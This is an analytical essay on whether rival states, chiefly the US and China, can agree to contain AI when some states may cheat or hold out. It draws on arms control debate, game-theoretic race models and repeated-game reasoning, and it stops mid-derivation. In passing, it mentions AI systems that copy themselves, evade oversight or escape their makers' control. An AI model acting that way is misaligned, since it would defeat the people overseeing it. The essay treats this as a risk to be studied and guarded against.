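# Can rival states cooperate to contain dangerous technology when some will ignore the agreement?

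## What containment asks of states, and the objection that it assumes goodwill

Containment of a technology means keeping its development, spread and use within enforceable limits, and being able to stop it. A dangerous technology usually brings military or economic power too, so containing it across borders requires rival states to hold back from something each wants. Governments have tried this with battleships, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and poison gas, with mixed results. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, distrust each other. Even if they reached an agreement, there could be a holdout, a state or group that stays outside it, leaves it, or joins and ignores it.

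Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, made the word "containment" prominent in this debate with *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines it broadly as the ability to control and limit technologies, and if need be to close them down, at any stage of development or deployment. The term comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan wanted to keep the Soviet Union within its borders. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) proposes a programme as broad as Kennan's, with laws, treaties, company culture and public pressure all working at once, but he seeks a balance of power between people and their tools rather than the containment of a rival state.

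### Why Suleyman thinks technologies escape control

Useful inventions spread as they get cheaper and easier to use. Suleyman treats this as close to a law of history. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, Gutenberg's, and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile; a little over a century later, the world had more than two billion combustion engines. Inventors also lose control over how their inventions are used. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers just wanted music. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*, take from the book four reasons why AI should be even harder to contain: it has uses everywhere, it improves very fast, it can give a small group outsized power, and it acts increasingly on its own.

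Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. Only the United States has used them in war, in 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed, the new states that keep trying to build them, and a long list of accidents and close calls.

Suleyman's law that "foundational" technologies spread is weaker than it looks. A technology more or less has to spread before anyone would call it foundational, so his sample excludes any that governments managed to hold back. Even without the law, there is reason to worry about AI, because software is easy to copy.

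The book ends with ten steps toward containment, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology. Several concern safety research, audits, companies and public movements. States would use export controls to slow development and gain time, build AI themselves to learn how to steer it, and reach an international agreement, "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty". Yet in the later essay Suleyman also calls it inevitable that AI will be everywhere, so the treaty he has in mind would manage a spreading technology more than ban it, with the power to close it down held in reserve.

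Reviewers were hard on the ten steps. Mitcham and Fuchs found many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic", though they mainly criticised an Apollo-style programme for AI safety. They found the treaty less far-fetched, but doubted that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI work around the world. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, called most if not all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" in a review of *The Coming Wave*, and blamed bureaucracy and cost. Suleyman wants to strengthen the nation-state, but Khooshabeh and Underwood answered that no state can contain such technology alone, that a world of sovereign states breeds competition, and that containment will require states to give up some sovereignty. None of these reviewers spends long on why a particular rival would refuse, a question that critics of arms control discuss at more length.

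### The objection

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, give the fullest version of this objection. They argue that states cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. If the United States accepts limits, they argue, others will use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They also argue that no one could verify compliance. Nuclear weapons can be monitored because they often need parts that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI system would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which competitors are very unlikely to give. McBride and Thierer favor continued talks with other governments about safety, but no binding agreements.

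*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 article in the Washington Free Beacon, bases its case on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five recognised states had the bomb at that time, and four more, including North Korea, have acquired it since. The article argues that American promises to defend allies did far more than the treaty to keep the number down.

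An older school of thought, led by the strategist Colin Gray, lies behind both pieces. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, sets out Gray's reasoning that the political hostility that drives states to arm also stops them from accepting limits that matter. Once relations turn cordial, states can easily agree to limits, but by then the limits hardly matter. Arms control therefore "is either impossible or unimportant", which Gray called the arms control paradox. Sibylle Bauer summarizes the paradox as arms control being impossible when needed and not necessary when possible, but she holds that it arguably remains useful. In a foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Payne calls it "fanciful" to expect that negotiating will by itself make relations benign. Dodge adds that adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient, while the United States continues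 to comply with them.

The paradox is a strong argument against the hope that talks will turn enemies into friends. It is much weaker against narrower deals, because it assumes that hostility rules out either every useful limit or none. Two governments can each want an advantage over the other and still both want to avoid a particular accident.

The latest proposal met this objection within days. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Elliot Leavy replied with *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), and President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Beijing thought the plan favoured the United States. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from China,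 and China's commerce ministry responded with hostility (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to race share the aim of containing China, in Kennan's sense of the word rather than Suleyman's, and they blamed a zero-sum mindset (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no deal can leave both better off. If the contest is of that kind, a slowdown could not favour both China and the United States, and at most one set of accusers can be right.

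Amodei himself accepts part of the objection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as still thinking a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research early to show China that the United States is serious, try very hard for a deal, and resume only if the deal failed and China seemed determined to race.

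Some critics make things easy for themselves by attacking a one-sided pause when the proposal is for a mutual one, a habit that Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* sends up. McBride and Thierer have a better argument than that: a mutual pause would *turn out* to be one-sided. Their argument, together with the worry about North Korea, contains three claims:

- Rivals gain by racing, so each will want to go on developing even if the other holds back.
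- Members will cheat unseen, because nobody can check well enough or soon enough.
- Holdouts will undo the rest, because one state or group outside the agreement can build the dangerous thing anyway.

These can be true or false independently of one another. North Korea's bomb is evidence about holdouts, but it has little bearing on whether China would be better off racing the United States. Even with good inspection of every member, a non-member would still be free to continue developing the technology.

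### A bargain between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin answered the objection about goodwill three decades before Gray's 1992 book on why arms control must fail. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in a passage Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), presents arms control as an enlargement of military strategy. It says that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Even if neither side likes or believes the other, both have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, describes military preparations and even war itself as "nonzero-sum-game activities".

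Donald Brennan, who edited another book on the subject in 1961, proposed that arms control should reduce existing hazards by more than the risk it introduces. By that standard, a treaty that somebody evades may still be worth having. The sceptics' long lists of violations are therefore weaker evidence against a treaty than they seem, because one also has to know how much harm each violation did and what would have happened without the treaty.

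The 1961 argument establishes that enemies can have something to bargain over, but not that the United States and China do in AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks they do, because neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the building of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks. McBride and Thierer think AI is unlikely to create new threats of mass destruction, and they see American leadership as the safer course. Someone who doubts that a shared disaster is likely has little reason to give up a lead to prevent it. Part of the disagreement about trust is therefore about how large the danger is, which a better treaty text would not settle.

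### Two games and what an agreement would need

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, clarifies the disagreement. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. A state defects when it does what an agreement or a shared interest forbids, which here means racing while the other holds back. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state can do better by changing only its own. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

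In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each state is to race alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both racing is the only equilibrium, and it gives each state 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back changes none of these payoffs. Critics of an AI treaty usually have this game in mind.

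The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here each state likes joint restraint best:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. That gives two equilibria, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both race. Fear of being the only state that stopped leads to the bad one. If we treat the numbers as amounts instead of ranks, and let *p* be the chance that B holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. But if stopping alone would be a catastrophe, worth −6 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed 8/9. Two states that both sincerely prefer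 restraint can still race each other if neither is nearly certain that the other will hold back, which is why Wagman makes restraint depend on each side's confidence that the other is also constrained.

An agreement can also change the payoffs. If, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it deducts two points from any state that races while the other keeps its word, cheating yields 2 and mutual restraint yields 3. Each state then does best to hold back as long as the other does. Their motives are as selfish as before, but they no longer gain by cheating. Wagman likewise aims to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that states are better off complying.

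All of this assumes that both sides prefer some outcome to an open race, and the terms of a deal have to respect that shared interest. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign anything that keeps it permanently in second place, so such a deal would fail even with perfect inspection.

The two-point penalty needs verification, a way for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement. On this point, defenders of strict limits start from distrust as much as their critics do (see, for example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The penalty also needs a response that the violator expects in advance, because detection alone does not hurt a cheater. Dodge, though scornful of arms control as Washington practises it, asks for much the same thing. She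 wants Congress to require an analysis of the most likely violations and the administration to spell out concrete consequences for them.

None of that stops a state that never signs, or one that signs and walks away, as North Korea did with the NPT. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some governments may be reckless enough to build superintelligence whatever others decide, and it calls for monitoring and strict enforcement. Members would then need to control what holdouts can obtain. McBride and Thierer say that such control was workable for nuclear weapons because the components were scarce and costly. Advanced AI still takes vast amounts of money, talent and compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems), but they expect that barrier to fall quickly. The Washington Free Beacon article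 adds that hackers already use open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download. Both claims concern what outsiders can obtain, so they would need an answer even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely.

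## Whether the contest is zero-sum: what each state gains by racing or holding back

If the contest between states A and B were strictly zero-sum, they would have nothing to agree on, and neither friendlier relations nor better inspectors would help.

Suppose the first state to build superintelligence gains 10 and the other loses 10, with the present situation worth 0 to both. If states A and B are equally capable and both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0 to each on average. Stopping is also worth 0, so neither has a reason to sign an agreement. Now suppose the winner also has a 20% chance of losing control of the system, in which case each state loses 90. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 90 = −18 to each, while stopping is still worth 0. A and B are still rivals and want the prize as much as before, but each is now 18 points better off if both stop.

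Wasted spending can also keep the contest from being zero-sum. If each state spends 3 points on the race, each saves 3 when they call it off, even with no danger of disaster. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models ordinary military competition in a similar way. In his model, states arm to deter attack, to take territory, and to get their way in disputes. But arming to deter makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for the arms, which gives its rival more reason to arm. Both would be better off competing less, though the danger of war limits how far they can cut their arms.

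The AI race is therefore almost certainly not zero-sum in the strict sense. That alone doesn't show that the states would cooperate, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and they race anyway. Whether A and B would hold back depends on how much each would gain by racing while the other holds back, and on how much each minds the other getting ahead.

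### When states care about the gap

Political scientists call a state's gain compared with its rival's its relative gain. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) makes the pessimistic case. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own survival, knowing that a partner may later become an enemy. A state will therefore turn down a deal that makes it richer if the other side would gain more. The Open University applies the idea to the United States and China, where either might give up gains from trade because it worries about the other's security position.

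Grieco wrote the idea as a formula:

value of a deal = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

In Grieco's formula, *k* measures how much a state minds a gap between its partner's gain and its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's prose does. Suppose a deal brings a state 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. If *k* is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts, although its partner gains more than twice as much. If *k* is 1, the value falls to −10 and the state refuses. Lieshout also complained that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state will join an ally who profits far more from the alliance if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. A state that faces a shared disaster should likewise compare the deal with the disaster first, and only then compare its own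 gain with its partner's.

The formula also leaves more room for agreement than its pessimistic reputation suggests. If two states split a joint gain equally, the gap is zero and both accept, however large *k* is. With a *k* of 1, each needs at least a third of the joint gain, and with a *k* of 5, each needs about 45%. Concern for relative gains therefore narrows the range of acceptable terms but doesn't eliminate it. The contest would be strictly zero-sum only if a state cared about nothing but the gap, and such a state would be indifferent to a catastrophe that ruined both sides equally. Grieco's states watch the gap in order to survive, so they would want to avoid that catastrophe.

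Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. Lieshout's numbers, with *k* at 1, give a rough illustration if we add a third state that takes no part in the deal and gains nothing. If the first state compares its gain with the average of the other two, which is 30, the gap is only 5, and the deal is worth 20 to it instead of −10. A state has less reason to refuse a deal to hold back one rival when it also has others to keep up with.

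Grieco thought Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. In their later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions. Even if he was right, the result gives limited reassurance about AI, because two states lead in it and each measures itself mainly against the other.

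In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) shifted the focus from what states want to the constraints they face, above all whether force is usable. Even a state that cares only about its own long-run welfare must worry about relative gains if a rival could use its lead to attack successfully later, but it can accept a deal that gives its partner more if the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits. Grieco found this model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states care about relative gains.

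Powell's condition supports the critics of an AI treaty in the case they care about most. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China very destructive, which should make each less worried about the other's gains. Superintelligence might change that. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were very sudden and the system could defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. Force would then be usable again, and a small lead could matter a great deal.

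### How likely a disaster has to be

To see when racing alone stops paying, let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster, and *r* the chance that whoever builds superintelligence brings the disaster on. If both states hold back, each gets 0. A state that races while its rival holds back gets (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* on average. That is more than 0 only while *r* is below

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

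If the risk of disaster is below this threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that losing hurts as much as winning helps. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival because the risk of disaster is the same whichever state wins, and a state that races might be the winner. The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

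With the earlier numbers, where winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90, a state's average payoffs on either side of the threshold are these:

| What the state and its rival do | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| The state holds back alone | −14 | −26 |

The threshold concerns the temptation to race against a rival who is holding back, so it doesn't depend on the harm of being beaten, because a state can't lose to a rival who isn't racing. But people who argue for racing talk mostly about being beaten, and that harm does affect how confident a state must be in its rival before holding back. At a 20% chance of disaster, state A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do so. If being beaten were as bad as the disaster itself, at −90 instead of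 −10, the game would still be a stag hunt, but A would need to be 80% sure that B would hold back.

Concern for relative gains raises the threshold. In Grieco's formula, a lone winner's payoff is its own gain plus *k* times its lead over the loser, while a disaster that hits both equally creates no gap. With a *k* of 1, winning is worth 30 instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. A 20% chance of disaster is then enough to make the game a stag hunt for states that ignore the gap, but states that count it remain in a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. That may hold for trade, but the prize in this contest is largely the lead itself, so the effect is hard to dismiss.

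Losing the race may do a state little harm if the benefits of AI spread to everyone. Suppose the loser's payoff stays at 0 and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Both states then prefer an open race to joint restraint whenever the chance of disaster is below about 5%. They have no reason to make a treaty, although the contest is far from zero-sum, since both expect to gain from the race. Someone who doubts, as McBride and Thierer do, that AI will create new threats of mass destruction would see the contest roughly this way.

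Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing places states well above the threshold. They accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that it also implies three dangers. A rival who saw the advantage coming might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, betting that the war would stay limited. A system able to overpower a nuclear state would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and they think control is hardest to keep when capabilities leap so suddenly. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain power over their own country, which could end democracy in the United States. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

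This is a good argument against anyone who believes in the prize but not in the danger. It is less persuasive on how much trust the states would need. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a joint race. If only one state races, their text implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses these two scores, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) On the text's version, a state should hold back if it sees just an 11% chance that its rival will too. But Katzke and Futerman score holding back alone only one point below racing together, while in the realist theory they adopt, nothing worse can happen to a state than being at an enemy's mercy.

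They also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence. In this case, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the technology, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America does not. If the United States treats Chinese supremacy and loss of control as equally bad, it faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome by building and 20% by waiting, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building below 10% would change its mind. A warning that superintelligence is dangerous would not be enough, because the calculation already includes that danger.

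### When one state is ahead

The simple threshold assumes that the rivals are equal and that a state which holds back gives up the benefits of winning. Older work on AI races considered unequal rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled competing teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. They found that hostility between teams makes disaster more likely and, less obviously, that knowing too much about a rival's progress can too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build on that model but allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning, which the earlier model did not.

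The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses develops the technology more slowly but with no risk of disaster. A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *w*, where *w* is the winner's advantage, so at a *w* of 1 the winner takes everything. If there is a disaster, both states lose *C*.

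The chance of winning also depends on the size of the lead, Δ, and uncertainty about the technology, σ. When both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*b*, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With a σ of 0.1, *b* is 1.5, so racing multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the two states start level, that raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

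Comparing average payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. In both, *m* is the *rival's* chance of winning when the two states do the same thing.

- A state pauses in answer to a pause if *C* ≥ *w*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*b*)) × *m* − 1.
- A state pauses even against a racing rival if *C* ≥ *sw*/(1 − *s*) × (*e*^*b* − 1) × *m* − 1.

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, *m* is one half and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both did the same, so *m* is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. The leader then answers a pause with a pause at any cost of disaster, and pauses against a racing laggard once *C* exceeds 1.35. The laggard answers a pause with a pause above 3.56, but pauses against a racing leader only above about 16.4. The stable outcomes are:

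| Cost of disaster, *C* | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.59 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.59 to 3.56 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.56 to 8.86 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.86 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the situation "Preemption" when a race is certain and "Safe Harmony" when a pause is certain. When either could happen, they call it "Trust", because each state pauses only if it expects the other to. How sure it must be depends heavily on the cost *C*. When *C* is 2, each of two equal rivals must be 79% sure that the other will pause, but when *C* is 5, about 20% is enough.

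They call the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races "Subversion". At a *C* of 2 and a gap of 0.2, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, which is worth the added risk to it. The leader still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing would expose that win to a 15% risk. The laggard spoils the pause here because it has less to lose from a gamble. But inequality can also favor restraint. At a *C* of 5, equal rivals could still frighten each other into a race, while the unequal pair pauses without needing any trust.

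Compared with pausing, a disaster at the threshold of 1.59 is about four times as bad as winning safely is good. Two equal states that pause can each expect 0.5, so winning safely adds 0.5 and a disaster takes away 2.09. The threshold may sound lower largely because it is measured from zero rather than from the 0.5 each state can expect from a pause. The simple formula, with the same 15% chance of disaster, gives a ratio of 5.7, which is fairly close given how differently the two models treat a pause.

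The results are sensitive to the other inputs. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. Reducing only the winner's advantage, to 0.7, lowers them to 0.81 and 5.91. The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, but note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. At 5%, equal rivals would race when *C* is below 2.93 instead of 1.59.

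A more basic limit is that, in this model, even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. A pause in this sense is closer to a slower, more careful race than to a ban. A state that expects to win that race has an obvious reason to favor it, and might refuse a treaty under which nobody wins. The model therefore supports an agreement on pace more directly than a permanent halt.

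Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, reach a gloomier result with a simpler model. Two equal countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets there first. Let the first country receive *F* and the other *G*, let *x* be the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and let *c* be the expected cost to both if anybody accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, so it pays when

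(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *G*) > *c*.

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country beats a racing rival one time in five, then racing too would raise its chance of winning to one in two, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from disaster is below 18, and in a coordination game if it is above 18, where both prefer the baseline pace if they can count on each other. At a 15% chance of disaster, the loss from the disaster would have to exceed 120 for this to be a coordination game.

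In the RAND model, a country never holds back against a rival that accelerates, however much harm a disaster would do. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates all the danger, so a second adds none, and joining the race always improves a country's odds of coming first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state does hold back against such a rival when the harm exceeds an upper threshold of 8.86. They assume that the winner's safety level determines the risk, so a state that keeps pausing preserves some chance that a careful developer wins.

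Which assumption is right could change a state's best choice. Both reckless projects might get built, and either could cause the disaster. With the numbers in the earlier table and a 20% risk from each project, two racing states would face a 36% chance of disaster, and racing together would be worth −32.4 to each. Holding back while the rival races would be worth −26, so a state would do better to stay out of the race even after its rival had entered it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a rising joint risk would change the game, but nobody knows how much a second project would add to the danger.

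A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential risks that build up over time. Root, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues disagree about a good deal, but in all three models self-interest favours restraint only when the perceived danger is large.

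### Beliefs, leaders and other states

Leaders act on the danger they believe in, and rival leaders may disagree about how large it is. Suppose, in the earlier table, that A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%. A would hold back if B did, but B would race even if A held back, because it expects to gain 5 by doing so. A can work this out, so it races too, since it expects −18 from racing and −26 from holding back alone. B's lower estimate therefore leads both states to race. Even if B shared A's fears, A might not know it, because B would offer the same reassurances whether or not it was worried.

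An agreement can work despite this kind of disagreement if it changes what racing is worth. In the example, B's temptation is 5 points, so a penalty of more than 5 points would be enough if B expected to face it, even if B never accepted A's view of the risk. If B estimated the risk at 1%, its temptation would be 9 points. The less a government fears the technology, the more the agreement has to rely on penalties or rewards.

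In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no state that understood the danger of superintelligence would refuse a ban, because racing to build it is suicidal. They therefore rely on convincing leaders of the danger. They say people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone dies, odds that Yudkowsky and Soares consider badly wrong.

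If disaster were certain, Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion about temptation would follow, since no state would gain by racing alone. Restraint would still not protect a state whose rival built the system anyway, which explains why they also call for enforcement, by military force if necessary. But their argument depends on "understood" meaning that leaders accept disaster as certain. A leader who accepted a 5% estimate would have understood what many AI researchers say, and would still face the bet that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss. By the simple threshold, that leader should turn it down only if the disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say that human extinction is easily that bad, but a ruler weighing his own prospects might disagree.

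Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. This is evidence that even a defiant government avoids certain destruction. But it is little evidence that such a government would avoid a gamble with a good chance of success, and North Korea took that kind of gamble when it built the weapons.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move states toward a pause. They cite the open letters of 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Public concern is growing, but the polls mostly measure whether people expect harm, while *C* in the model is how bad the harm would be compared with victory. American voters also do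 not set Chinese policy, and a government gives up little by signing a declaration.

Leaders may also value victory differently from the countries they lead. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger, which it is for a democracy, but it could be the main attraction for the person who would hold that power. An ageing ruler might hope that superintelligence would greatly lengthen his life, and see a delay of 20 years as no better than defeat. Roussel and colleagues mention that American parties, which fight a presidential election every four years, may put the next one ahead of the country's long-term interest. Any of these motives would raise the value of winning in the formula, and so the risk a leader is willing to run.

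Coming first could also be worth less than the racers think. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may focus more on building the most advanced models and China on putting AI to wide use. If a follower can quickly copy the leader's work and profit from it, *F* and *G* move closer together and a state gains less by racing. In their numerical version, raising the second country's payoff from 40 to 80 cuts the temptation from 18 to 6. China might then find it easier to accept second place in building the technology than second place in power. But if Washington could use its lead to coerce Beijing, Powell's problem would return.

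The recent models of the AI race have only two players, although Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman allowed for more. Roussel and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that few states have the computing power and talent to compete, but they expect additional players to make a pause harder. One reason is that each state must be confident that all the others will hold back. In the earlier example, A needed to be 44% sure that B would hold back. With five capable rivals deciding independently, A would need to think each was about 85% likely to do so. Having more states may reduce the worry about relative gains, as Snidal argued, but still make a shared pause more fragile, because any one of them can start the race.

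## How repeated dealings and delays in detection change the incentive to cheat

In the games so far, each state chooses only once. Under a real agreement, states A and B would keep choosing for years, and each could react to what the other had done. A state tempted to cheat would have to weigh its immediate gain against how its rival would respond after finding out.

### Retaliation in place of trust

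Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, asked how egoists could come to cooperate with no authority above them. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's move from the previous round. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, and Tit for Tat won again.

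He found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War. Soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, in defiance of their own commanders. They could easily have shelled the enemy's ration wagons, but the enemy would then have shelled theirs. Axelrod's article version of *The Evolution of Cooperation* concludes that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship will last, and applies this lesson to the United States and the Soviet Union. The trenches were an easy case, though, because everybody notices a shell at once and no single volley could have won the war.

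A more general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If players care enough about the future, a game repeated with no known end has equilibria with almost any average payoffs, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. These equilibria include both joint restraint and racing forever, so selfish rivals can sustain restraint but won't necessarily do so.

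The end has to be unknown because a player has no reason to hold back in a round it knows is the last. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI pause with a fixed expiry date would have this weakness unless both governments expected to need each other's restraint afterwards.

### How long a violation can stay hidden

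*T* is the payoff for cheating, *R* is the payoff for joint restraint and *P* is the payoff when both states defect. A state usually cares less about later payoffs, partly because it is impatient and partly because the relationship may end. The discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to the next quarter compared with this one. At a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 3 every quarter is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total.

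Now suppose B will answer a violation by racing forever, which Axelrod calls permanent retaliation, but needs *L* quarters to detect the violation and respond. If A cheats, it gets *T* for *L* quarters and *P* from then on. Restraint is at least as good for A if

*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ [*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*] / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

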